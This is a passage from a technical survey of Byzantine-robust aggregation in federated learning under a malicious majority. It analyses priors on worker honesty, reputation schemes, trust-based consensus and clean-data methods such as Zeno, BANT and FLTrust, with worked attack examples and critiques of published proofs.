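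Attackers can easily exploit a server that reasons this way. Suppose three honest workers report −1 and there are seven attackers. If three attackers also report −1 and the other four report +1, the split is six to four, and at $p = 0.3$ the formula gives odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour of +1. If only two attackers report −1, the split is five to five, as in the impossibility argument, and the odds are even for every $p$. The formula also compares only two cases and leaves out others, such as no worker being honest. At $p = 0.3$, that is about 13 times as likely as exactly those three workers being honest.

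A more careful server would allow for copying. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker reports the honest value. A randomly chosen worker then reports the right value with probability

$$s = p + (1-p)\,q,$$

and each report multiplies the odds for its own side by $s/(1-s)$. Attackers want $s = 1/2$, because then no report carries any information. They get it by choosing $q = (\tfrac12 - p)/(1-p)$, which is possible whenever $p$ is at most one half. For $p = 0.3$ this gives $q = 2/7$, so on average two of seven attackers copy the honest workers. If $p$ is above one half, $s$ is above one half whatever the attackers do, and the larger group stays the better bet. So the limit of one half is still there, and knowing that most workers are malicious does not reveal which ones.

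### Unequal beliefs

Now suppose the server trusts some workers more than others. Three workers with $p_i = 0.9$ send one kind of update, and seven with $p_i = 0.5$ send another. Each of the three contributes a factor of $0.9/0.1 = 9$ and each of the seven a factor of 1, so the odds are $9^3 = 729$ to 1 in favor of the three, and adding a hundred more workers with $p_i = 0.5$ would not change them.

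Most of that confidence comes from the independence assumption. If a single operator runs the three trusted workers, so that they are honest or compromised together, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds fall to 9 to 1. Partial dependence also lowers the odds sharply. Suppose each of the three still has a 10% chance of being malicious, but 1 percentage point of that comes from a shared flaw, such as a bad software update, that would compromise all of them at once. The odds are then about 69 to 1.

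The same problem also arises when strangers get a belief above one half. At $p_i = 0.6$, each stranger contributes a factor of 1.5, and 17 of them outweigh the three trusted workers. If one party created all 17 as false identities, together they should contribute only a single factor of 1.5. A server that cannot tell who controls an account should therefore set $p_i = 0.5$ for strangers.

Setting $p_i$ below one half is also risky. At $p_i = 0.4$ the formula counts a stranger *against* the side it supports, so 17 false identities could discredit the three trusted workers by agreeing with them. It is safer to give no influence to a worker that is more likely malicious than honest.

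### From a limit on number to a limit on weight

The server can include its beliefs in an aggregation rule by giving each worker $i$ a weight $w_i$. The *weighted median* of a parameter is the value with half of the workers' total weight on either side. If honest workers hold more than half of the weight, the weighted median stays between the smallest and largest honest values. It could exceed every honest value only if workers reporting values above that range held at least half of the weight, but those workers are all malicious and so hold less than half.

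So the requirement $f < n/2$ becomes

$$\sum_{i \text{ malicious}} w_i \;<\; \tfrac12 \sum_i w_i .$$

A server could give each of its three trusted workers a weight of 3 and each of the seven strangers a weight of 1, for a total of 16. If all seven strangers are malicious, they hold only 7, so the weighted median tolerates 70% attackers. But if one trusted worker is malicious too, the attackers hold 10 and control the result. Weighting also doesn't remove the impossibility, because if the malicious workers could be any group holding half of the weight, the server would again have two explanations that it cannot tell apart.

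In a weighted vote, the best weight for each voter is the logarithm of its odds of being right, provided that voters err independently and the server knows how often each one errs. *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (Park and Lee, 2024) uses this result. If honest workers are always right and malicious ones always wrong, a worker that the server believes is honest with probability $p_i$ gets the weight $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. This weight is about 2.2 for a trusted worker with $p_i = 0.9$ and 0 for a stranger with $p_i = 0.5$, so the server ignores strangers.

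For the same ten workers, the table gives the probability that attackers hold half of the weight or more.

| Weights | All ten workers independent | One operator runs the trusted three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 30.8% | 29.8% |
| 3 for trusted workers, 1 for strangers | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| Trusted workers only | 2.8% | 10.0% |

Ignoring the strangers is the safest choice against attacks if the trusted workers are independent, but the model loses the strangers' data. For example, if the three trusted workers are large hospitals and the seven strangers are honest clinics with different patients, the model never learns from the clinics' patients. The scheme in the middle row keeps some of that information but is riskier. If one operator runs all three trusted workers, the two weighted schemes are equally risky, so ignoring the strangers does not improve security.

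These percentages also depend on the 0.9 and the 0.5 being right, which the server can't confirm from the workers' updates. If the true probability that a trusted worker is honest is 0.6, the odds in favor of the trusted workers are about 3.4 to 1 instead of 729 to 1.

### What a wrong guess of $f$ costs

A cruder prior is an estimate $\hat f$ of the number of malicious workers, which the trimmed mean and Krum both need. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) worked out what happens when this estimate is wrong in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*.

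If the estimate $\hat f$ is too low, a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers may have no error bound against the actual number, $f$. Suppose the five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and three attackers each send 50. A server that expects three attackers trims three values from each end and averages the rest to get 1.15. If it expects two, it trims only two from each end, so one of the 50s remains and the average is 13.3. The attackers can make this average arbitrarily large by sending larger numbers.

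Too high an estimate costs less but is not free. For $f \le \hat f < n/2$, Chen and colleagues proved that any rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ attackers has a robustness coefficient of at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

when $f$ attackers are present. A version of Krum that first averages each update with its nearest neighbours comes within a factor of 84 of this bound, so the bound has the right form, although 84 is a large constant. With 100 workers, it gives these values:

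| Actual attackers $f$ | $\hat f = 10$ | $\hat f = 30$ | $\hat f = 49$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 30 | no guarantee | 0.75 | 2.33 |

A server that prepares for 49 attackers but faces ten has a lower bound almost ten times as high as that of a server that guessed correctly. This is because a rule designed for 49 attackers has to allow for almost half of the updates being false, so it can't make full use of them when they are honest. The coordinate-wise median needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but it is effectively always set for the maximum. With 100 workers and no attackers, its coefficient is 0.96, the same as the bound for $\hat f = 49$.

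The server's beliefs about individual workers give an unreliable estimate of $f$, the number of attackers. If three workers each have a 0.9 probability of being honest and seven have a 0.5 probability, the expected number of attackers is $3(0.1) + 7(0.5) = 3.8$. A server that rounds this up to 4 underestimates $f$ with probability 30.8%, and in all of those cases attackers make up at least half of the workers. A better estimate of $f$ would not help in those cases, because the server needs information about *which* workers are honest.

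### Learning honesty from behaviour

Most servers don't start with good beliefs about individual workers, so many researchers have tried to learn them during training. The server compares each worker's updates with some reference, raises its belief in workers that match, and lowers it for the rest. Whether this can work against a malicious majority depends mainly on where the reference comes from.

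Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, keep a record of good and bad updates for each worker. The starting belief is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. In their experiments both of its parameters are 3, which gives a mean of 0.5. After $g$ good and $b$ bad updates, the worker's estimated reliability is

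$$\frac{3+g}{6+g+b}.$$

The server multiplies this by the size of the worker's dataset to get its weight in the average. It blocks a worker permanently once it is more than 95% sure that the worker's true reliability is below one half. For a worker that sends only bad updates, the formula gives 94.5% after five rounds and 96.7% after six. (The paper gives five rounds as the minimum, perhaps because it counts from zero.)

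To decide which models are good, the server averages the submitted models and measures each one's similarity to that average. It then discards models whose similarity is too far from the median similarity, recomputes the average, and repeats until there are no more models to discard. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that this method requires more than half of the workers to be good.

Suppose instead that seven attackers submit the one-parameter model +1 and three honest workers submit −1. The average is 0.4, so the attackers' similarity to it is 1 and the honest workers' is −1. The median similarity is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.92. With the published threshold of two standard deviations below the median, the server discards everything below −0.83. It therefore discards all three honest workers' models and gives each of those workers a bad mark. After six such rounds the server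 has blocked them permanently, so they can't come back even if some attackers leave later.

The method does well when attackers are a minority. In tests with ten workers on handwritten digits, three attackers labeled all their images as 0. The method's error rate was 3.0%, compared with 11.6% for the coordinate-wise median and 79.0% for MultiKrum. All attacks in the main comparison involved 30% bad workers. On CIFAR-10, the server blocked very few of the workers whose images were merely very noisy (2.7% in the runs with 100 workers), but these workers hardly affected accuracy.

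Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, estimate honesty afresh in each round. The server starts from the plain average of the updates and their spread around it. It then alternates two steps. First it computes, for each worker $i$, the probability of honesty

$$\pi_i = \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{L_i}\right)^{-1},$$

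where $\varepsilon$ is the current estimate of the malicious fraction and $L_i$ is larger the closer the worker's update is to the average. Then it recomputes the average and the spread with the $\pi_i$ as weights, and sets $\varepsilon$ to one minus the mean of the $\pi_i$. (As printed, the algorithm starts with every $\pi_i$ at exactly 1. This makes $\varepsilon$ zero and the formula never moves from there, so the code presumably starts a little lower.)

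Unlike the trimmed mean, the method doesn't require anyone to guess $f$. When eight of the 20 workers were attackers sending sign-flipped gradients, it reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the coordinate-wise median reached about 64%. MultiKrum also reached 88%, but only after the experimenters had set it to keep 12 updates, the true number of honest workers.

This method also judges each update against the group as a whole. In the derivation, the server looks for the most compact set containing more than half of the updates, and seven coordinated attackers out of ten can form a very compact set. In the example where attackers send +1 and honest workers send −1, the first average is 0.4, which is 0.6 away from the attackers and 1.4 away from the honest workers. The server therefore assigns the attackers higher probabilities of honesty, which moves the next average towards them.

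A server with prior beliefs could use them in this formula by replacing the shared odds $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ with worker $i$'s own odds $(1-p_i)/p_i$. It would also have to start from an average of the workers it trusts, because otherwise the majority would still determine the first reference. Karakulev and colleagues gave every worker the same starting belief and did not test this variant.

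*Using workers that are always wrong.* Park and Lee go one step further and turn bad workers into a source of information. In their setting each worker sends only the sign of each gradient entry, which saves bandwidth, and the server takes a weighted vote. If worker $i$ sends the wrong sign with probability $e_i$, the best weight is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}.$$

A worker that is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is wrong half of the time gets 0 because its vote is noise. A worker that is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.2, so the server reverses its vote and gets as much information from it as from the first. An attacker that reliably inverts its gradients therefore does no harm if the server knows its error rate. The most damaging attack against such a server is to flip signs at random.

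But the server has to estimate the error rate $e_i$, which it does by counting how often a worker disagrees with the weighted vote. Every worker starts with a weight of 1, so if most workers invert their signs, the first votes mostly come out inverted. The honest workers then seem to be wrong most of the time, and the server gives them negative weights, which flip their signs in later votes.

In experiments with 15 workers, accuracy was almost the same as without attacks as long as fewer than half of the workers inverted their signs. Training failed when nine did. The model still learned something when 12 workers flipped their signs at random, and so did a model trained with an ordinary unweighted vote. Random votes tend to cancel, which leaves the three honest workers to decide the outcome. The 12 attackers did less damage than the nine because the nine inverted their signs consistently.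 Training therefore survived a weak attack, which is little evidence of what a coordinated majority could do.

Two other approaches have, or may have, the same dependence. In *RobustFed*, Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong (2021) borrow a crowdsourcing technique that infers the right answer to a task and each contributor's reliability at the same time. Their server starts from the median and equal reliabilities, and they assume fewer than 50% attackers. In their introductory example, two of three contributors agree to within 0.02 on five numerical questions and the third is often far off, so the method correctly discounts the third. If the first two had colluded to give the same numbers, the method would have produced the wrong answer with the same confidence. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) combines a running Bayesian belief about each worker with a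 learned policy for choosing which workers to prioritise. Its evidence is anomaly signals, so it can work only if honest workers look less anomalous than attackers.

A server can judge updates against an outside reference instead of comparing them with one another. *FLTrust* (2020), for instance, compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data, and claims a bounded error for any number of malicious workers.

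### Evidence that attackers cannot produce by agreeing

Another kind of outside reference comes from research on groups of robots that share measurements over a wireless network, often without a central server. Each robot repeatedly averages its value with those of its neighbours until all of them agree. In the classical theory, honest robots are guaranteed to agree only if the number of attackers is less than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate paths between any two robots. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) proves that agreement is possible with any number of attackers if each message comes with some independent evidence about its sender.

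A robot can collect physical evidence by measuring how strongly a signal arrives from each direction. Two signals from the same transmitter have very similar directional profiles, so if ten supposed robots all transmit from one device, their profiles reveal this. Cameras and lidar can also help by checking whether a robot is where it claims to be.

In the model, each message from worker $i$ brings a trust observation $a_i(t)$ between 0 and 1. The receiver keeps a running total,

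$$\beta_i(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(a_i(k) - \tfrac12\right),$$

and listens to worker $i$ only while this total is zero or more. A single observation can easily be wrong. But suppose that observations of honest workers average $\tfrac12 + d$ and those of malicious ones average $\tfrac12 - d$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its mean, the probability of misjudging a given worker after $m$ observations is at most

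$$e^{-2md^2}.$$

To get this below 1%, the receiver needs 58 observations if $d = 0.2$, 231 if $d = 0.1$, and 922 if $d = 0.05$.

The number of attackers does not appear in this bound because the receiver judges each worker separately, on evidence that doesn't depend on what the others send. More workers mean more chances for a mistake, but this effect is small. With $d = 0.1$, keeping the chance of any mistake below 1% takes at most 346 observations for ten workers and 576 for a thousand.

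Yemini and colleagues rely on the following conditions:

- Observations of honest workers average strictly above one half, and observations of malicious workers strictly below.
- The observations are independent of one another. Those about any given worker also follow the same distribution over time.
- The honest workers can reach one another through honest workers alone. A trusted server connected to everyone meets this condition automatically.
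- Everyone knows a limit on the size of legitimate values, so that a single early message can't do unlimited damage.

Under these conditions, with probability 1, every receiver eventually stops making mistakes, and the attackers have no influence from then on. In a pure averaging problem, however, the effect of a false value that entered the average early on never completely disappears. The robots can reduce this error by collecting trust observations before they exchange values, and the error shrinks exponentially with the length of this waiting period. *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)* (2024) analyses an alternative without a waiting period, in which each robot stays anchored to its own initial value while evidence about the others builds up.

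Training a model recovers from attacks better than averaging does, because minimizing the loss keeps moving the parameters towards the right answer after the attackers are gone. *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence to the true optimum of the honest workers' average loss, and reports simulations in which this happened despite a malicious majority. Besides the trust observations, the proof requires each honest worker's loss to be smooth and strongly convex, the parameters to stay within a known bounded region, and the step size to shrink at a suitable rate. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition.

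This does not contradict the impossibility proof. The trust observations give the server information from outside the updates. With enough of them, the server has very unequal beliefs about its workers, as in the example with odds of 729 to 1. The survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) likewise attributes the tolerance of arbitrarily many attackers to assumed bounds on the average trust values.

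It is much less clear whether federated learning can get such observations. Yemini and colleagues mention it as one application of distributed optimisation, but a server that communicates with phones over the internet can't measure the direction of their radio signals. The wireless test detects false identities, so a hijacked phone with its own transmitter would pass it while sending poisoned updates. The observations could also fail to be independent. If a wall distorts an honest robot's signal in the same way every time, more measurements will repeat the mistake. The 2022 work discusses extensions to observations with memory, but no extension can help if the evidence about a worker is misleading on average.

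### Attackers that behave well first

When a server learns which workers to trust from their behaviour, attackers can build up trust before they attack. In the scheme of Muñoz-González and colleagues, a worker with 50 good updates and no bad ones has an estimated reliability of $53/56$, or about 95%. If it then turns malicious, the server blocks it only after 69 bad updates, compared with six for a new worker. The server still tests every update and discards those that look bad, but an attack subtle enough to pass that test enters the average with almost full weight.

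Park and Lee's vote has a similar weakness because it counts errors over the whole run. Suppose a worker has a 10% error rate for 900 rounds and then inverts its signs, which raises the rate to 90%. Its overall error rate stays below one half for another 900 rounds, so its weight stays positive during that time.

The server can shorten this period by giving older evidence less weight. With the same Beta prior, if each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it, seven bad rounds are enough to bring a worker's estimated reliability below 50%, however long its perfect record was. But an honest worker's estimated reliability can then never rise above about 81%, because its earlier good work also loses weight, and a short run of unusual data could get it blocked. The discount also doesn't help much against a worker that attacks in only one round out of ten.

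Karakulev and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping no record of workers' past behaviour. They tested attackers that alternated between honest and malicious updates, with up to nine of the 20 workers malicious in a round, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 89% to 90%. A worker gains nothing from past good behaviour, but the server can't use a long honest record either, so each round depends on an honest majority.

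Patience is especially effective for a majority. Suppose that all ten workers behave well for 50 rounds and seven of them then switch together to a false update. Everyone has the same reliability of $53/56$, so the odds formula gives

$$\left(\frac{53}{3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 97{,}000$$

to 1 in favour of the seven attackers. At the start, when every belief was 0.5, the odds were even. Fifty rounds of accurate observation have made the server confident in the wrong side.

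The robot results exclude this attack by assuming that a malicious worker's observations average below one half from the beginning, however well it behaves. That assumption is reasonable for a false identity whose radio signal comes from the wrong place, but not for a score based on conduct. If such a score averaged 0.6 for 100 rounds and 0.4 afterwards, the running total would take about another 100 rounds to return to zero. Yemini and colleagues note that their analysis extends to observations whose averages settle on the correct side only in the long run. The server would then still exclude the attackers eventually, but training may end first.

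## Testing each update against clean data held by the server

A server that holds a *clean dataset*, a small sample it knows to be uncorrupted, can test every update as it arrives, so it doesn't need a track record for each worker. The dataset can be easy to make. *FLTrust* uses 100 examples, few enough for people to label by hand, and cites Google, which had employees type on Gboard to produce such data.

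In the impossibility argument, one group of five workers sends updates near −1 and the other sends updates near +1. If −1 is right, and the server has a few clean measurements of the right value with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2, it can pick the group closer to the average of its measurements. With one measurement, the server picks the wrong group 31% of the time, and with 25, only 0.6% of the time. The number of workers in each group doesn't affect these error rates, so nine attackers have no more influence on the choice than five.

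Attackers can respond by sending values close to the honest one. If they send −0.9, the server picks the wrong group 45% of the time even with 25 measurements, but its error is then only 0.1. So clean data limit the attackers' influence to differences too small for the server to detect with those data.

### Zeno: trying out each update

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, have the server try out every update before using it. In each round the server waits for all the updates and then draws a fresh batch of clean examples, usually four in their experiments. Let $\hat L$ be the loss on that batch. Each update $u$ gets the score

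$$s(u) = \hat L(x) - \hat L(x-\gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms measure how much the loss would drop if the server took a step with this update alone. The last term penalises long updates, so that a harmful update that the server keeps does less damage. The server then discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the other $n-b$. It must choose $b$ so that $f \le b < n$.

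Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss $x^2/2$, and is currently at $x = 2$, with step size 0.1 and $\rho = 0.0005$. The honest gradient, 2, would move the model to 1.8 and reduce the loss from 2 to 1.62. Its score is this reduction of 0.38 minus a penalty of 0.002, which is 0.378. The reversed gradient, −2, would move the model to 2.2 and raise the loss to 2.42, so with the same penalty its score is −0.422.

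If three honest workers send 2 and seven attackers send −2, a server with $b = 7$ averages exactly the three honest updates. With $b = 5$, the average also includes two of the attackers' updates and falls to 0.4. Attackers can outscore the honest workers by sending any value between 2 and about 34, but in this example every such value reduces the loss more than the honest update does.

Zeno still needs a guess about the number of attackers, but unlike the trimmed mean it allows a guess above one half. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on what happens in a single round, under three assumptions:

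- On average over the random choice of clean examples, $\hat L$ equals the true loss $L$.
- The loss on any single example has a curvature between $\mu$ and $M$. Since $\mu$ may be negative, this includes losses that are not convex.
- Honest updates are correct gradients on average, with variance at most $V$ and mean squared length at most $Q$.

Let $\bar u$ be the average that the server adopts. If $\gamma \le 1/M$ and $\rho = \beta\gamma^2/2$ for some $\beta > \max(0,-\mu)$, the theorem states that

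$$\mathbb{E}[L(x-\gamma\bar u)] - L(x) \le -\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\frac{(b-f+1)(n-f)}{(n-b)^2}\,V + \frac{(M+\beta)\gamma^2 Q}{2}.$$

The first term on the right is progress. With small enough steps, the last term becomes negligible, but the middle term doesn't, because it shrinks only as fast as the progress does. With 20 workers and 12 attackers, the fraction in the middle term is 0.125 for $b = 12$ and 2.5 for $b = 16$, the value that Xie and colleagues used in their experiments with 12 attackers. Overestimating the number of attackers by four therefore makes this term 20 times as large.

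Part of that increase comes from the proof. With $b = 16$ the server averages four updates, and the squared error of their average is at most the average of their four squared errors. That average is at most a quarter of the total squared error for all eight honest workers, so the factor is 1 instead of 2.5.

A second result covers workers whose data differ, provided the clean examples represent all the workers' data combined. It bounds the average squared length of the gradient by a sum that includes the term $4bQ/n$. But under the same assumptions, this squared length can never exceed $Q$. The bound therefore adds no information when $b$ is more than a quarter of $n$, which includes every malicious majority.

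### Why one clean example is not enough

The variance of the clean loss doesn't appear in Zeno's theorem, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a single clean example per round is enough in theory. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) points out an error in their proof, which treats the updates as fixed and averages over the choice of clean examples, as if the two were independent. The updates do arrive before the server draws the examples, but the server uses those examples to select which updates to keep. After the selection, the loss on the same examples is no longer a fair estimate of the true loss.

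An example shows how much damage it can do. Suppose every data point $z$ is either +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the loss on it is $\frac12(x-z)^2$. The true loss is then $\frac12x^2 + 50$, and the model is already at the minimum, $x = 0$. Twelve of the 20 workers are malicious, and the server uses $b = 16$ with the same step size and penalty as before. Each honest worker averages over 100 data points and sends a value close to 0. Six attackers send −100 and the other six send +100.

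The server now draws one clean example. If it is +10, an update of −100 would move the model to 10 and reduce the loss on that example from 50 to 0. After a penalty of 5, the update scores 45, while the honest updates score close to 0. All four updates that the server keeps therefore come from attackers, the model moves to 10, and the true loss doubles from 50 to 100. If the example is −10, the server keeps four updates from the other six attackers, and the true loss also doubles. The attackers don't need to know the example because their updates cover both cases. The theorem would limit the rise in true loss to less than 1 here.

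More clean examples reduce the problem. The average of $N$ examples is typically about $10/\sqrt N$ from zero. An attack outscores an update of zero only if it leaves the model within twice that distance of zero, so the expected rise in the true loss is at most about $200/N$, or 50 for four examples and 2 for a hundred. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, one example worked nearly as well as 16, but the attackers were a minority that only flipped labels.

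### BANT: weights from a trial loss

Molodtsov and colleagues propose a method called BANT that takes the error from a small clean dataset into account. The server keeps $N$ clean examples throughout training and calls the loss on them the *trial loss*, $\hat L$. It measures how much each worker's update would reduce it,

$$\theta_i = \hat L(x_t) - \hat L(x_t - \gamma u_i),$$

and turns the results into weights that carry over from round to round:

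$$w_i^t = (1-\beta)\,w_i^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{\max(\theta_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(\theta_j,0)}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\sum_{i:\,\theta_i>0} w_i^t u_i .$$

All weights start at $1/n$. The server doesn't need to know $f$, but it has to choose $\beta$, which sets how fast old weights fade. Keeping some of the old weight protects an honest worker that draws an unlucky batch of data. Attackers can also build up weight by behaving well, but they can't use it to push through an update that raises the trial loss, because the server leaves such updates out of the sum.

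In the example with three honest workers sending 2 and seven attackers sending −2, let $\beta$ be 0.5. After one round, each honest worker's weight has risen from 0.1 to 0.217 and each attacker's has fallen to 0.05. The server ignores the attackers' updates and moves the model by $3 \times 0.217 \times 2 = 1.3$ times the step size. The honest gradient would move it by 2 times the step size, and the server gets closer to that in later rounds as each honest worker's weight approaches one third.

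For a convex trial loss, the combined step can't raise the loss if each of its parts lowers it. For other losses it can, since two updates may each lead into a different valley while their average ends on the ridge between them. The theorem for BANT therefore assumes convexity. It bounds the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ rounds by

$$\frac{4n}{\beta(n-f)}\cdot\frac{\hat L(x_0)-\min\hat L}{\gamma T} + 6M\gamma\sigma^2 + 3\delta + 4\zeta(N),$$

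where $\sigma^2$ limits the noise in honest gradients and $\delta$ limits how far the honest workers' losses differ. The term $\zeta(N)$ is the error from judging updates on $N$ examples, and it falls roughly as $1/N$. More training doesn't reduce $\delta$ or $\zeta(N)$. The number of attackers affects only the first term. With 80% attackers, $n/(n-f)$ is 5, so this part takes five times as many rounds to fall to a given level as with none.

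The theorem requires at least one honest worker in every round. Molodtsov and colleagues count the server as one of the devices, so its gradient could meet this condition.

A second version, AutoBANT, looks for the weights that make the trial loss of the *combined* step as low as possible:

$$w^t \approx \arg\min_{w}\ \hat L\Big(x_t - \gamma\sum_i w_i u_i\Big), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

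This removes the factor $n/(n-f)$ and the need for convexity, but the server must solve a small optimisation problem each round, and any inaccuracy in the solution adds to the error.

### Comparing gradients instead of losses

Zeno and BANT evaluate the loss separately for every worker. It takes less computation to calculate one gradient $u_0$ from the clean data and compare all the updates with it.

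Cao and Lai (2019), in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use such a gradient to filter out false updates. In its simplest form, a distance filter keeps an update if

$$\lVert u_i - u_0\rVert \le \tau .$$

The average of the updates that pass is also within $\tau$ of $u_0$. Its distance from the true gradient is therefore at most $\tau$ plus the error of $u_0$, however many attackers there are. If $\tau$ is half the length of $u_0$, every accepted update points within 30 degrees of $u_0$. Cao and Lai prove that their algorithm converges to a neighbourhood of the best model regardless of the number of attackers.

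The threshold $\tau$ is hard to choose. A small $\tau$ excludes honest workers with unusual data, while a large one lets through more harmful updates. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise the method for being sensitive to this choice.

**FLTrust** has no threshold. The server computes the cosine of the angle between each update and its own,

$$c_i = \frac{\langle u_i, u_0\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert},$$

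sets negative values to zero, rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and takes a weighted average:

$$F = \frac{\sum_i \max(c_i,0)\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i}{\sum_i \max(c_i,0)} .$$

The server uses its own update only as a reference and leaves it out of the average. Including it would give an update computed from 100 examples the maximum weight of 1 and reduce the honest workers' share of the average.

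Setting negative weights to zero is essential. Suppose three workers send $u_0$ and seven send $-u_0$. Without this step, the weighted updates add up to $10u_0$, because the negative weights flip the reversed updates back. But the weights add up to −4, so dividing by their sum gives $-2.5u_0$ and the model moves backwards. With the negative weights set to zero, the result is $u_0$.

Attackers do better with updates that point partly in the server's direction. An update almost perpendicular to $u_0$ gets hardly any weight, and one almost parallel to it does little harm, so the best attack lies in between. If every honest update has cosine $h$ with $u_0$, a short calculation shows that the component of $F$ along $u_0$ is never smaller than

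$$\frac{2h\sqrt\alpha}{1+\sqrt\alpha}$$

times the length of $u_0$, where $\alpha$ is the honest fraction. For $h = 1$ this is 0.83 when half of the workers are honest, 0.67 when a quarter are, and 0.48 when a tenth are. The protection therefore weakens gradually and doesn't collapse at one half. But the bound is proportional to $h$, which can be small when the clean dataset is small and the server's gradient is noisy. With $h = 0.2$ and a tenth of the workers honest, the component is only about 0.1, and attackers control most of the remaining, sideways movement.

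The theorem behind FLTrust's claim of a bounded error for any number of attackers assumes that the clean data and all the workers' data come from the same distribution, and that the loss has a curvature between $\mu > 0$ and $M$. According to the proof, the distance to the best model shrinks in each round by the factor

$$q = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4M^2}} + 24\gamma\Delta + 2\gamma M, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mu}{2M^2},$$

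apart from a constant error, where $\Delta$ falls as the clean dataset grows. But with this step size the last term equals $\mu/M$, which makes $q$ greater than 1 in every case. For $\mu/M = 0.1$ it is at least 1.099, and for $\mu = M$ at least 1.87. The bound grows from round to round and guarantees nothing, and no other step size fixes this. The cause is an early step in the proof that allows the combined update to miss the true gradient by twice that gradient's length, which would be enough to reverse it.

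If every worker is malicious, the claim itself is false. For example, suppose the loss is $\frac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ with two or more parameters, and all workers send the same vector, almost perpendicular to the gradient. Their weights are tiny, but only relative weights matter, so the server still takes a full step in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, this increases the distance to the minimum by about 0.5% per round and more than a hundredfold over 1,000 rounds, even though the server's own gradient is exact.

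**Zeno++** is for asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and doesn't wait for slow workers. A server that works this way has no set of updates to rank, and one attacker can send many messages in a row. *Zeno++* (2019) therefore judges each update against a fixed standard. The server keeps a gradient $v$ computed on clean data, which may be a few steps old, and rescales the arriving update to a vector $g$ of the same length. It accepts $g$ if

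$$\gamma\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\lVert g\rVert^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon .$$

The term $\gamma\langle v,g\rangle$ approximates the drop in the clean loss. In the one-parameter example, it is 0.4 for the honest gradient, close to the true drop of 0.38. The server doesn't need to know who sent the update or how many attackers there are, but someone has to set $\rho$ and $\epsilon$.

Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the test depends only on the angle between them and on that length. It accepts an update when

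$$\cos(v,g) \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

With the settings from the experiments ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$), the limit is −0.08 when $v$ has length 1, so the test rejects most updates that point the wrong way. But once $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, the limit is below −1 and the server accepts every update, even an exactly reversed gradient. The steps are short by then, which limits the damage in any one round.

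The theorems for Zeno++ assume that $v$ is close to the true gradient on average and never close to zero. *Zeno++* notes that their bounds hold even if only malicious updates arrive. This is because the bounds count only the steps that the server accepts, so they don't limit how long the server may have to wait for an acceptable update.

For losses that are not convex, the theorem supports a limited error but not convergence to zero. With steps of size $1/(MT)$, the error bound falls in proportion to $1/(a\sqrt T)$, where $a$ is a constant the server chooses. But the theorem also requires $\rho/\gamma$ to be at least $a\sqrt{MT}$. If $a$ stays fixed, this requirement soon makes the test so strict that even an update identical to $v$ fails it, and shrinking $a$ fast enough to prevent this stops the bound from falling.

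### When no worker is honest

The methods behave differently when none of the updates is good. In the one-parameter example, the model's parameter is 2 and the honest gradient is 2. Suppose all ten workers send −2.

| Method | What the server sets, besides the step size | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Zeno | $b$ and $\rho$ | The server adopts −2 and the model moves to 2.2 |
| BANT | $\beta$ | No update lowers the trial loss, so the model stays at 2 |
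| Distance filter | $\tau$ | The server rejects everything if $\tau$ is less than 4 |
| FLTrust | nothing | All weights are 0 and the formula divides by zero, so the server has to skip the round |
| Zeno++ | $\rho$, $\epsilon$ and how often to recompute $v$ | The server rejects everything and waits |

When no workers are honest, Zeno is the only one of these methods that moves the model the wrong way, because it always accepts the highest-ranked updates, however bad they are. A minimum score, as in Zeno++, would prevent this. The other methods stop updating the model, which protects it but lets attackers halt training. If even a few workers are honest, their updates pass the test and training can continue.

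### What the clean data must be like

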